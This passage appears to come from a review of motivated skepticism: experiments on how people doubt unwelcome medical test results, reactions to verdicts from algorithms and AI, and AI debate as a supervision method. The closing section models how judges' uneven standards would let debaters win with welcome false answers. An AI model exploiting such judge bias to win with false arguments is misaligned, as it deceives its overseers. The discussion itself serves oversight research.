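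In a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy. Only some participants knew what the study had found, so the researchers could compare their ratings with those of people who had no result to like or dislike. Participants' beliefs about whether the policy worked and their preferences each contributed to bias in how they judged the methods. This agrees with the Konstanz experiment, in which expectations and the content of the news both affected acceptance.

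Hutmacher and colleagues acknowledge that measuring beliefs and wishes separately does not fully disentangle them. People may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is a bias to be more critical of evidence that conflicts with one's beliefs. Some think that people should judge a study or test by its methods alone. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that beliefs may be a poor guide if people have trusted only agreeable sources. Experiments can test whether people follow Bayes' rule but not whether they should. Hutmacher and colleagues consider the basic effect robust because many studies have replicated it, and they think the field needs better study designs more than new theories.

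### An experiment that would separate wishes from expectations

A direct test would independently vary how welcome a result is and how likely it is. Researchers could invent an enzyme and tell half the participants that it raises the risk of a disease, and the other half that it protects against that disease. Within each half, some would hear that 1 person in 15 has the enzyme, and others that 14 in 15 do. Everyone would then take a test described as 90% accurate and be told that they have the enzyme.

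A person who reasoned only from the figures would think the result 39% likely to be right if the enzyme were rare and 99% likely if it were common, whether it was harmful or protective. If people rated the test as less accurate for a harmful enzyme than for a protective one with the same stated frequency, their wishes would probably be the cause. The researchers would have to tell participants that the enzyme has no effect until old age and does not run in families. Otherwise, healthy participants could reasonably conclude that they were less likely to have a harmful enzyme and more likely to have a protective one.

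Before the test, participants should also estimate their chance of having the enzyme. If those who believed it was harmful gave lower estimates than those who believed it was protective, their wishes would have affected their expectations, and private knowledge of their health could not easily explain the difference. The researchers could then compare people who gave the same estimate, to see whether wishes also affect how people judge the result. But people in the two groups who give the same estimate may differ in other ways, such as how optimistic they are, so this comparison would no longer be fully randomized.

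Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem in research on politics. Participants gave their median estimate of a fact, the figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source then told them it was too high or too low, and they judged whether the source was truthful. Since both messages seemed equally likely to them, neither should have changed their opinion of the source. But they were more likely to judge it truthful when the message suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

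The same method would work for a cholesterol test. Suppose a woman thinks her level is as likely to be above 190 as below it, and a laboratory that is either always right or always wrong reports that it is above. She would expect this report half the time from either kind of laboratory, so it gives her no evidence about which kind this one is. If people in her position trust the laboratory less after hearing "above" than after hearing "below", surprise cannot be the reason, even if wishful thinking influenced the original estimate of 190.

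The method works only if people state the figure they believe. A woman who expects 180 but says 190 to prepare herself for bad news would be surprised to hear that her result is above 190, and could distrust the laboratory only because of that surprise. Researchers could reduce this risk by paying people for accurate estimates. Researchers should also ask directly how much people trust the laboratory, because someone can request a second test without distrusting it.

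## Whether the doubt responds to the quality of the test, and what people do next

Researchers can learn how people treat an unwelcome result by varying the quality of the test. The simplest defence view predicts that quality makes no difference, while the quantity-of-processing view predicts that it matters only after bad news. Kunda's version of the defence view falls between these two.

The expectation view also makes a prediction here, and it is easily mistaken for the quantity-of-processing view's. The table shows how often each result would be right if the test were equally good at detecting illness and health:

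| Share of people with the condition | Result | 95% accurate test | 75% accurate test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Unfavourable | 83% | 43% | 40 points |
| 20% | Favourable | 99% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | Unfavourable | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| 50% | Favourable | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

When a condition is uncommon, even a calm person should care much more about the quality of the test after bad news than after good news, because most people are healthy and good news is probably right even if the test is poor. The two views differ clearly only when the condition is common. If half of people have it, a calm person should respond equally to the quality of the test after either result, but on the quantity-of-processing view, people with good news would still hardly notice the test's quality.

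### Feedback from someone who had no choice

In 1998, Ditto and colleagues published three experiments on this question. In the first, participants received flattering or unflattering feedback about themselves from another person, who had either chosen freely what to say or been instructed to say only good or only bad things. Feedback given under instructions is almost worthless as evidence of what the other person thinks.

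Participants who received unflattering feedback concluded that the other person disliked them if that person had chosen freely, but much less so if the person had been following instructions. Participants who received flattering feedback drew much the same conclusion either way.

The second group made a common mistake, which *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes as inferring people's lasting traits from behaviour that their situation fully explains. One of the four causes the paper discusses is incomplete correction, in which people first take the behaviour at face value, then adjust too little for the circumstances. So the participants with unflattering feedback were reasoning better than people usually do, like the Cornell students who solved Wason's card problem when they disliked the rule.

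Expectations could produce part of this difference. Suppose a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that a stranger will like him, and that people who choose what to say express their real opinion 90% of the time. Freely chosen praise raises his estimate to 97%, and freely chosen criticism lowers it to 31%. If the stranger was following instructions, the feedback is uninformative and the estimate stays at 80%. Learning about the instructions should therefore change his estimate by 17 percentage points after praise and 49 after criticism. A calm participant would still have made some allowance for the instructions after praise, but an experiment could easily miss a change of that size.

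The second experiment is harder to explain by expectations alone. Ditto and colleagues gave some participants a demanding mental task at the same time, and those who received unflattering feedback then stopped allowing for the other person's lack of choice. If people rejected criticism automatically to protect themselves, being busy should not have made them less ready to reject it. But in Kunda's version of the defence view, people need time to find a justification, so this version also predicts that distraction will reduce their doubt. The experiment shows that the doubt takes effort, but not that the effort was even-handed. Hutmacher and colleagues still treat how people arrive at motivated judgements as an open question.

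Doubt also seems to take effort when people have nothing at stake. *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) contrasts two ideas about belief. Descartes thought people can understand a claim without believing it, while Spinoza thought they believe it at first and can only reject it afterwards. In three experiments, participants read false information about a criminal defendant or a college student. Those who had to do another task or hurry were more likely to believe it, and they used it when sentencing the defendant or saying how much they liked the student.

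These participants had no personal reason to want the information to be true or false, so mental load probably reduces doubt about all sorts of claims. Its effect in Ditto's experiment therefore doesn't show why Ditto's participants gave unflattering feedback extra thought. They may have disliked it or been surprised by it.

### When something else could explain the result

The third experiment used the saliva test for TAA deficiency. Ditto and colleagues told participants that something other than their true enzyme status could have produced their result, and varied how likely this was. Participants with unfavourable results rated the test as less accurate when the alternative explanation was more likely, while those with favourable results gave similar ratings in both cases.

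Participants were more willing to accept that they had the deficiency when they had little reason to suspect a mistake. This is strong evidence against the idea that people reject bad medical news no matter how well supported it is.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the quantity-of-processing view over the expectation view. Healthy students probably thought the deficiency unlikely, so the expectation view also implies that the chance of an error should have mattered more to those with bad news. To separate the two views, researchers could repeat the experiment with a deficiency that participants believe 80% of people have. If the expectation view is right, trust would then depend on the quality of the test mainly after a favourable result. In Renner's second cholesterol screening, people who got unexpected good news responded to whether their two readings agreed, which suggests that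 surprise plays a role.

### A stated accuracy rate that made no difference

Ten years earlier, Croyle and Sande told some participants that the enzyme test was 95% accurate and others that it was 75% accurate. Contrary to the later finding, this made no reliable difference to how participants judged their results. But those with unfavourable results were less likely to request a definitive follow-up test if they had been told the first test was 75% accurate.

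The simple defence view can explain both findings. On that view, people doubted the bad result because it was bad, and a poor test gave them an excuse not to pursue it further. The findings are harder to explain on the quantity-of-processing view, because people who think hard about a bad result should notice whether the test is wrong one time in twenty or one time in four.

The way Croyle and Sande described the test's quality may have mattered. An accuracy rate is an abstract fact about a large number of tests, and a test that is 95% or 75% accurate sounds like one that usually works. When people are given a specific alternative explanation, they can ask whether it applies to them. It also gives them the kind of reason that Kunda says people need before they reject an unwelcome conclusion, because "something else caused it" is more convincing than "it might be one of the wrong ones".

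Participants may also have disbelieved the accuracy figures, as many did in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments. A paper strip that gives a result in a few seconds doesn't look 95% accurate. If participants judged the strip for themselves and ignored the stated figure, the two groups would have given similar ratings.

A small experiment could also have missed a real difference. Suppose there were 20 people in each group, and ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points. The groups would then have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the figures changed people's ratings by 10 points, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about two times in three. But it would almost certainly detect the 40-point change that a calm person should show when 20% of people have the condition. So a null result would show that people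 did not make full use of the accuracy rate, but they could still have made some use of it.

The requests for a follow-up suggest that participants noticed the test's accuracy rate, because it affected whether they wanted another test. The ratings suggest otherwise, but the requests are probably the better guide because they show what people were prepared to do.

It may seem perverse to want a definitive test less when the first one was poor. Whether it is depends on how likely people thought the deficiency was to begin with. Suppose that an unnecessary treatment and a missed illness each do 100 units of harm, and that the definitive test is always right. Its value after an unfavourable result is then the harm it would be expected to prevent:

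| Chance of illness before the first test | Accuracy of the first test | Chance of illness after an unfavourable result | Harm a definitive test would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 83% | 17 units |
| 20% | 75% | 43% | 43 units |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 50 units |
| 5% | 75% | 14% | 14 units |

People who start with a 20% chance of being ill should want the definitive test more if the first test was poor. But healthy students who start at 5% should want it less, because after an unfavourable result they are probably still healthy if the test was poor, but have even odds of being ill if it was good. The behaviour that looks most like denial in Croyle and Sande's experiment could therefore be reasonable. But if a missed illness did 1,000 units of harm, even these students should want the definitive test more after a poor first test, and the requests in the experiment would again look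 like a mistake.

Croyle and Sande also asked participants about their symptoms and habits. Although people with unfavourable results doubted the test, they remembered more symptoms and behaviour that fitted the deficiency than people with favourable results did. This fits better with the idea that people with bad news search their memories for longer and find evidence on both sides than with the idea that they search only for reasons to feel safe. They may also have been looking for signs of the deficiency, as people commonly do when they have a possible diagnosis in mind.

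The experiments make it unlikely that people discount strong and weak tests equally. The evidence comes from the ratings in the 1998 enzyme experiment and the requests for follow-up in the 1988 one. These results are much easier to reconcile with Kunda's version of the defence view.

### Whether people who doubt a test do less about it

Doctors worry about doubt mainly because a patient who doesn't believe a result may not act on it. Experiments with an invented disease provide little evidence about this, because the researchers have to reveal the deception at the end of the session. They can record what people intend to do, but not whether they would have done it.

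Croyle and Hunt's experiment with the actor, reported in *Coping With Health Threat*, measured intentions of this kind. The actor's dismissive remark lowered students' concern, while the students' intentions depended on the actor's own test result.

Croyle and Hunt saw this as support for Howard Leventhal's self-regulation theory, in which people manage their fear of an illness and the danger it poses as partly separate problems. A reassuring remark can ease fear without changing what a person thinks should be done about the danger. Doubt could work the same way. A woman might tell herself that the test strip is probably wrong, feel better, and still make an appointment with her doctor.

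Alder and colleagues warn that people may not do what they say they will, partly because they want to give answers that others will approve of. A student who has just received bad news from an experimenter may be embarrassed to say that he plans to ignore it.

Researchers can study reactions to gum disease for longer, because it is real and people can do something about it every day. In 1992, McCaul, Thiesse-Duffy and Wilson studied how people reacted over time to being labelled as having gum disease or being at risk of it. Following people matters because doubt could fade after the first shock, and so might only delay action. Or people could accept the diagnosis at first and find reasons to dismiss it later, when cleaning their teeth properly has become tedious.

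A more recent trial measured what dental patients did after hearing about their risk. In *The effect of risk communication on periodontal treatment outcomes* (2019), researchers randomly assigned 97 adults with moderate oral hygiene to three groups. One group had an ordinary consultation, another also received an individual calculation of their risk of gum disease, and the third received the calculation along with help setting goals, making plans and monitoring their progress. King's College London's *Alerting patients to their personal risk of disease improves oral inflammation* reports that patients cleaned between their teeth more often only in the two groups that received the calculation.

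So telling people about a personal risk can lead them to do more about it, even if some of them doubt it. Many people in Renner's study said they had changed their diet after a bad cholesterol reading. But neither study shows that the doubters themselves acted. The dental groups had only about 32 people each. One dentist delivered the intervention, so its success may have depended partly on how that dentist talked to patients.

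Evidence about playing down a disease is more direct. Beck et al. gave 80 dental patients a persuasive message designed to change their beliefs about how serious gum disease was and how likely they were to get it. Patients who heard that it was serious were more afraid, had stronger intentions to look after their teeth, and reported following the recommended routine more closely. If people do more when a disease seems more serious, those who persuade themselves that it is mild will probably do less.

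However, the patients' belief that they could carry out the routine best predicted what they did. Someone who fully accepts a diagnosis but finds flossing impossible may do less than someone who half doubts it and flosses easily. McCaul, Glasgow and O'Neill (1992), in *The problem of creating habits*, tested treatments to encourage dental care in three experiments, one with 81 students already identified as at risk of gum disease. People wouldn't need such treatments if they acted on a risk as soon as they accepted it.

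Doubt should also matter less when the next step requires little effort or risk. Suppose a man would see a doctor if he thought his chance of illness was above 9%. An accurate reading of his test result would put the chance at 69%, but he dislikes the result and puts it at 40%. Despite this large bias, he still sees the doctor. The same bias would lead him to refuse an operation that he would accept only if he thought the chance was above 50%.

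The evidence so far does not show that people who doubt a test generally do less about it. In Ditto and Lopez's experiments, people with unfavourable results doubted the test more and retested themselves more. In Croyle and Sande's experiment, people were less likely to seek a follow-up after a test they knew to be poor, although they did not rate that test as less accurate. Researchers could test the link by recording how much each patient doubts a real result and then checking medical records for what the patient did, but they would also have to allow for how ill the patient felt. People with no symptoms have more reason to doubt a result and less reason to see a doctor, so those who doubt more might see a doctor less even if doubt had no effect on behaviour.

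### How well the findings have held up

Several experiments have found that people doubt unfavourable results from the enzyme test more than favourable ones, but many of these experiments share authors. Peter Ditto or Robert Croyle worked on each of the 1986, 1988, 1992, 1998 and 2003 studies. The Konstanz experiment is a useful check because a different team found the same difference using another invented condition.

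Not all later studies that used the enzyme test are replications. The Otago study had no group that received good news, and Howell and Shepperd studied whether people avoid learning their results.

Replicating the finding that people notice the quality of a test only after bad news takes many more participants than replicating the basic gap. Researchers have to show that quality matters more after bad news than after good news, whereas the basic gap only requires comparing two averages. Suppose the quality of the test changes ratings by half a standard deviation after bad news and has no effect after good news. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need about 125 people in each of its four groups, or 500 in all, which is about five times the size of the Konstanz experiment.

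### Ways to reduce the doubt

If people doubt results because they feel threatened, reducing the threat should make them more willing to accept good evidence. One method is self-affirmation, in which people think or write about something they value in themselves that is unrelated to the threat. Steele and Liu used this idea in their dissonance experiment.

In *When Beliefs Yield* (2000), Cohen, Aronson and Steele tested self-affirmation with evidence about political beliefs. People who had affirmed themselves were more persuaded by evidence against their own views on capital punishment. In another study, they were also more critical of someone who argued for their own side on abortion. The second result suggests that self-affirmation made people less inclined to favour whichever argument they liked, not just more agreeable.

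People may see a political belief, such as opposition to the death penalty, as part of who they are, but few see the result of an enzyme test that way. If people doubt medical results mainly because they are afraid of illness, feeling like a good parent or a loyal friend may not reduce their doubt much.

Research on general health messages suggests that self-affirmation has a small effect on belief. In 2015, Epton, Harris and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that self-affirmation increased acceptance of the message by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across 34 tests, and healthy behaviour by 0.32 across 46 tests. The larger effect on behaviour is another sign that people's actions do not depend only on how far they accept what they hear. Most of these experiments used warnings about habits such as smoking or drinking, and a warning addressed to everyone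 is easier to dismiss than a personal test result.

An intervention that made people believe bad news would not always help them. For the healthy student who starts with a 5% chance of having the disease, an unfavourable result from a 75% accurate test is wrong 86% of the time, so the student is right to doubt it. Researchers should therefore test any method of reducing doubt with both a strong test and a weak one, and after both good and bad results. A good method would make people more willing to accept bad news from the strong test but not from the weak one, and would make people with good news more careful about a test that often misses the disease.

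Clinics could also give people the information they need to judge a result correctly. Croyle and Sande's experiment suggests that an accuracy rate alone may have little effect on what people believe. A clinic could tell a patient that, of every 100 people like them who get this result, 43 have the condition and 57 do not, and offer a follow-up test to settle the matter. The patient would still want to be healthy but would have less to guess about, and people's wishes influence their beliefs most when they have to guess.

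## How people take unwelcome verdicts from machines

In the Konstanz experiment, students learned from a computer whether their risk was raised or reduced, and they accepted bad news less readily than good news. No student heard the result from a person, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have believed a doctor more. Most studies that compare machines with people come from marketing and computer science, and they cover prices, loans and job qualifications more often than health.

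People might react badly to an unwelcome verdict from a machine because they distrust machines in general, whatever the news. They might also prefer favourable outcomes and mark down any source that disappoints them. Or the source might matter only for bad news, so that they doubt a machine's bad news more than a person's but accept good news equally from both. These invented ratings show what each effect would look like if people rated the accuracy of a verdict out of 100:

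| Effect | Person, good news | Person, bad news | Machine, good news | Machine, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General distrust of machines | 80 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| Preference for favourable outcomes | 80 | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| Extra doubt about a machine's bad news | 80 | 80 | 80 | 65 |

A machine's bad news is rated 65 in every row. A study that uses only bad news cannot distinguish general distrust from extra doubt, and a study that uses only machines cannot distinguish extra doubt from a preference for favourable outcomes. Unlike the other two effects, general distrust doesn't depend on what people hope to hear, so it has no bearing on motivated skepticism.

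Patients may doubt bad news more when it comes from a machine for reasons other than wishing it were false. Suppose 20% of people have a condition, and a patient believes that doctors are right 95% of the time and machines 85% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the patient should consider bad news 83% likely to be right if it comes from a doctor and 59% if it comes from a machine. For good news, the figures are 99% and 96%. A calm patient who generally distrusts machines would therefore seem to distrust them only when the news was bad. If half of people had the condition, the gap between doctor and machine would be 10 points for both kinds of news.

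### Offers and applications

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, report that people respond more favourably to a worse-than-expected offer if an AI system makes it rather than a human, and more favourably to a better-than-expected offer if a human makes it. In their example, a customer takes an Uber into town and finds that the ride home costs three times as much. The customer is more likely to accept the fare, and to be satisfied with it, if an AI system set the price.

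Garvey and colleagues explain this by the intentions people see behind an offer. Someone who triples the price seems greedy and someone who cuts it seems kind, but few customers think a machine is either. In line with this, people responded better to a generous offer from a robot with a humanlike face and body than from one that looked like a machine.

An economic game with real money gave a similar result. TechRound reports that Suhas Vijayakumar, Yuna Yang and David DeFranza, of University College Dublin's business school, offered participants a choice between 10 cents and nothing. When the offer supposedly came from an AI, 49.2% accepted the 10 cents, compared with about 37% when it came from a human. People who refuse give up 10 cents for, at most, the satisfaction of rejecting a mean offer, and that satisfaction is probably smaller when they think an AI made the offer.

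These findings show less resistance to a machine's bad news, not more, but the news was an offer, which cannot be true or false as a claim can. A customer can pay the triple fare without deciding that it is correct, or refuse it without doubting that it is the price. The offers that Garvey and colleagues describe were also worse *than expected*, so they were surprising as well as unwelcome, as bad news about TAA deficiency usually is.

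A rejected application is closer to a diagnosis, because it implies something about the applicant. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies that compared reactions to acceptances and rejections. Participants were randomly told that an algorithm or an employee had decided on their application, for example for a loan or a membership, and then said what they thought of the company (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022). Accepted applicants thought less of the company if an algorithm had decided. Whether it was an algorithm or an employee made less difference to what rejected applicants thought.

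Yalcin and colleagues think that people take credit for an acceptance more easily when a person chose them, but can blame a rejection on either a person or an algorithm. Managers, however, had expected algorithms to cause trouble mainly when the news was bad. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* describes a study in which a country club accepted every applicant. Applicants liked the club better when the reviewer was a person called Sam, or an algorithm with Sam's name and a cartoon face, than when it was a robot. Telling people that a human was monitoring the algorithm did not help.

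The idea that people blame the decision-maker to protect their self-worth is close to the defence view. But the participants rated the company, and a rejected applicant can dislike a lender while accepting that it assessed the application correctly. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, also points out that people expect algorithms to be more objective than humans. Acceptance by an algorithm should therefore be more flattering, yet people didn't treat it that way. Their reactions seem to have had little to do with how accurate they thought the decision was.

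Neither explanation applies easily to medicine. A doctor who reports an enzyme deficiency is not acting out of greed, so a patient has little reason to be less suspicious of a machine than of the doctor. A private clinic that sells the treatment might be an exception. Patients there could reasonably prefer to get bad news from a machine, which does not profit from the sale, if they believed the clinic had not designed it to find illness.

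### Automated judgements about oneself

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 579 people a verdict on their own work. The participants worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers with a "Master" qualification can get better-paid tasks. They read about an algorithm that would award the qualification and said whether they expected to pass. The researchers then told each of them, at random, that they had passed or failed.

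Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. Reading that the algorithm made far more mistakes about some groups than others, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, lowered the ratings by only 0.40 points.

Workers who failed gave the algorithm lower ratings than those who passed, both among the 426 who had expected to pass and among the 153 who had expected to fail, so surprise does not explain the effect. If an algorithm makes both kinds of mistake equally often, people who think they will probably fail should find a fail at least as credible as a pass, but the workers who expected to fail still rated the algorithm higher when it passed them.

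However, people can call a process unfair without thinking it inaccurate. One of the six questions in the fairness score asked whether the process would make mistakes, which is similar to asking whether a test is accurate, but others asked whether it was fair to job-seekers or to the employer.

People also tend to judge human decision-makers more favourably when they get the outcome they want. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 litigants in which those who got what they wanted thought the court officials fairer. The outcomes were not randomly assigned, so the officials may have treated some of those who lost worse.

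Wang and colleagues did not test verdicts made by a person alone. But some workers read that staff would review the algorithm's decisions case by case, and failing lowered their fairness ratings by a further 0.42 points, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, workers resented failing more when people were involved in the decision, which fits Garvey and colleagues' explanation.

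*Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception* comes closer to measuring doubt. In its first study, 58 Israeli psychology students rated themselves on various traits and, about a week later, answered a short questionnaire on each trait. They then saw scores supposedly calculated from their answers. Some scores matched the student's own rating, while others were about 30 points higher or lower. The students rated scores below their own rating as less accurate (30.5 out of 100) than scores above it (45.6).

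Flattering and unflattering scores missed the self-ratings by about the same amount, so surprise is again a poor explanation for the difference. Surprise still seems to have mattered more than flattery, since scores that matched the self-rating averaged about 84 for accuracy, 46 points more than those that did not. But a score can be 30 points above a student's own rating only if that rating was 70 or less. The flattering and unflattering scores may therefore have concerned different traits, and students may have been surer of the traits on which they rated themselves highly.

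The students could also give up part of a small bonus to influence which questionnaires they retook. They gave up 15.7% of the possible bonus to retake those with unflattering scores and 5.8% to retake those with flattering ones. This resembles rechecking a test strip after bad news, but the researchers interpret it as a wish to learn about oneself. It is unclear from the payments alone whether the students wanted to correct the score or understand it.

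A verdict can also be unwelcome when it concerns someone else. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, aided by predictions from a fictitious AI lie detector. People followed the detector more when it was right 89% of the time than when it was right 54% of the time. But their judgments differed more from its predictions when it was more confident, especially when it was confident that someone was lying.

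Part of the effect of confidence may be arithmetic, because someone who always answers near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme prediction than from a mild one. That does not explain why participants resisted accusations more. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest because lies are rare, which is a version of the expectation view, and that accusing someone has negative social consequences. Given those consequences, a person might reasonably want more evidence for "lying" than for "honest". The participants also overestimated their ability to spot lies, and their changes either made the detector's judgements worse or did not improve them.

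### Diagnoses from AI systems

Many people distrust medical AI before it gives them a result. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 people, 62.8% said they would most trust a doctor working alone for a complex diagnosis, and 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor checked. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, participants rated the trustworthiness of a doctor who used AI for diagnosis at 3.62, compared with 3.88 for a doctor whose description did not mention AI.

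This distrust is not universal. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a decision about donating money with an AI chatbot or another person. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. The type of adviser made no difference to their donations, so even a clear difference in trust may not change what people do.

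Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) surveyed patients at a Texas breast clinic for *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*. If AI reported an abnormality, 88.9% would probably or definitely want a radiologist to review it, but only 51.3% would want AI to review an abnormality reported by a radiologist. Wanting an independent check would explain why patients wanted either kind of review, but not the gap of about 38 percentage points.

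The gap for abnormal mammograms could come from general distrust of machines, because Ozcan and colleagues did not ask the same pair of questions about normal results. *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* reports that 91% of patients wanted a radiologist to check a computer's diagnosis and 79% wanted a computer to check a radiologist's, when asked about diagnosis in general. That 12-point gap is smaller than the one for abnormal mammograms, which we would expect if the source mattered more for bad news. But the surveys also differed in their patients, diseases and wording, which could explain the difference.

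Women with a close relative who had had breast cancer had about three times the odds of other women of wanting a radiologist to review an abnormal finding from AI. They had more reason to expect an abnormality, so on the expectation view they should have been less inclined to doubt the finding. They also had more reason to be afraid, and may have wanted an expert's opinion without thinking the AI was wrong.

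In this survey, 92.6% of patients said they would have a diagnostic examination if AI reported an abnormality and the radiologist did not. The figure was 94.2% if only the radiologist reported one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The questions were hypothetical, and only about 15% of the clinic's screening patients took part.

An experiment with 1,606 American adults also suggests that people heed a machine's warning. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked them to imagine a scan for lung cancer. The low-risk reading gave a 1–2% chance of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. The other reading gave a 5–15% chance and recommended further imaging at once. Participants then chose which they would do:

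| Radiologist's reading | AI's reading | Share choosing immediate imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | None | 37% |
| Low risk | Low risk | 37% |
| Low risk | Medium risk | 52% |
| Medium risk | Low risk | 64% |

A warning from AI alone increased the share by 15 percentage points, even though the radiologist disagreed. A warning from the radiologist alone increased it by 28 points. People paid attention to the machine's bad news, but less than to the doctor's. General distrust of AI could explain the difference. No group received warnings from both the AI and the radiologist, so the experiment cannot show how much people discounted the machine's good news.

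Immediate imaging was also the cautious choice, so someone who thought the AI was probably wrong might still have wanted it. The participants, like Cioffi's students, were only imagining that they were ill, so they had little to fear.

People may care as much about the reasons for a verdict as about its source. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, people found a medical consultation more credible and persuasive when it explained the diagnosis. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that people facing dilemmas preferred an AI adviser that argued from their own values but recommended a different choice from the one those values supported. An unwelcome recommendation therefore does not always put people off an adviser. This is relevant to AI debate because the judge hears arguments as well as answers.

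### Second opinions and the amount of evidence people want

Asking for a second opinion is the closest everyday equivalent of rechecking the test strip, but it often has little to do with doubt. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a review of research on cancer patients, found that they most often wanted confirmation or reassurance about a diagnosis or treatment plan. Between 49% and 81% gave this reason, depending on the study. Some didn't trust their first doctor, and some wanted more information or the best specialist.

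People's willingness to seek a second opinion also varies greatly from case to case. In *But it sounded confident*, people read medical advice from a chatbot in 15 scenarios, and the share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 40.9% to 88.7%. To learn whether unwelcome news causes this variation, researchers would have to change the news while keeping the symptoms and the quality of the advice the same.

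*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* describes patients who had a chatbot interpret their test reports before a clinician explained them. These patients would normally see a doctor next anyway, so the visit would not show whether they believed the chatbot.

In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, 27.7% of the 519 people who had used AI before seeing a doctor said they had at some time skipped a visit because AI suggested they did not need one. Those who did accepted good news from a machine without having a doctor check it. Many may have been right to, since plenty of minor complaints need no doctor. The survey also has no figure for people who skipped a visit after reassurance from a nurse or a friend.

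None of these medical studies gives people both good and bad diagnoses from both AI and human sources. Most of the studies of offers and applications measure satisfaction, fairness or opinions of a company, not the decision criterion that Ditto and Lopez tried to measure with the test strip.

Their method could easily be adapted to compare AI systems with doctors. Researchers could tell participants that half of those tested have a condition, then give each one a favourable or unfavourable reading from an AI system or a doctor. Participants would pay a small amount for each further independent reading until they were satisfied. They would also need to estimate beforehand how often each source makes mistakes, because someone who thinks AI is less accurate should buy more readings after either result. Suppose people who thought the two sources equally accurate bought more readings after an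 unfavourable result from the AI than after one from the doctor, but the same number after a favourable result. General distrust of AI could not explain that difference.

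## Whether judges of an AI debate would demand more proof of an unwelcome verdict

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them, often after asking for more argument. The judge can argue with the debaters, which patients can seldom do with a medical test, although they can ask for another one if they dislike the result. How much argument judges want before they accept each answer is a fairly direct measure of their decision criterion. Ditto and Lopez had to infer this criterion from how long people watched a test strip.

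### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. People who cannot verify an answer may still be able to follow an argument between two experts who each have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers could train AI systems by rewarding the winners of these debates. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, this training should favour honest arguments.

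Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

The judge first read the question and stated how likely each answer was. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns of up to 750 characters, and a debater could use up to 250 of these for verified quotations from the story. At each turn the judge gave new probabilities, then either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty for another round.

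The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave the right answer 75% lost 0.42 points, and one who gave it 90% lost 0.15. The difference equals the penalty for about five extra rounds, so an unsure judge had good reason to keep reading.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of the usual way of training AI systems on human approval, in which a system can earn approval for an answer that only sounds true. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about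 a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with both methods.

### Why judges need the same standard for both answers

A judge who wants one answer to be true may accept it on less evidence than the other. A simple model shows how this affects the verdicts. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and each round of argument triples the odds in favour of one of them. Three rounds in four favour the right answer. The judge reads until the odds for either answer reach the level that he or she requires:

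| Odds required for the welcome answer | Odds required for the unwelcome answer | Judge is right when the welcome answer is true | Judge is right when the unwelcome answer is true | Average rounds read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% | 1.0 |
| 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 92% | 69% | 1.8 |
| 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 90% | 3.2 |

If each answer is true half the time, the judge with the uneven standard is right in 81% of debates, more often than the judge who always accepts 3 to 1. But this judge misses 31% of unwelcome truths and only 8% of welcome ones. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement and overlook the bias.

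The bias would matter more in training than in a single debate. With this judge, a debater defending a false answer wins 31% of the time if the answer is welcome and 8% if it is unwelcome. A developer who trained debaters by rewarding wins would therefore reward a welcome false answer almost four times as often as an unwelcome one.

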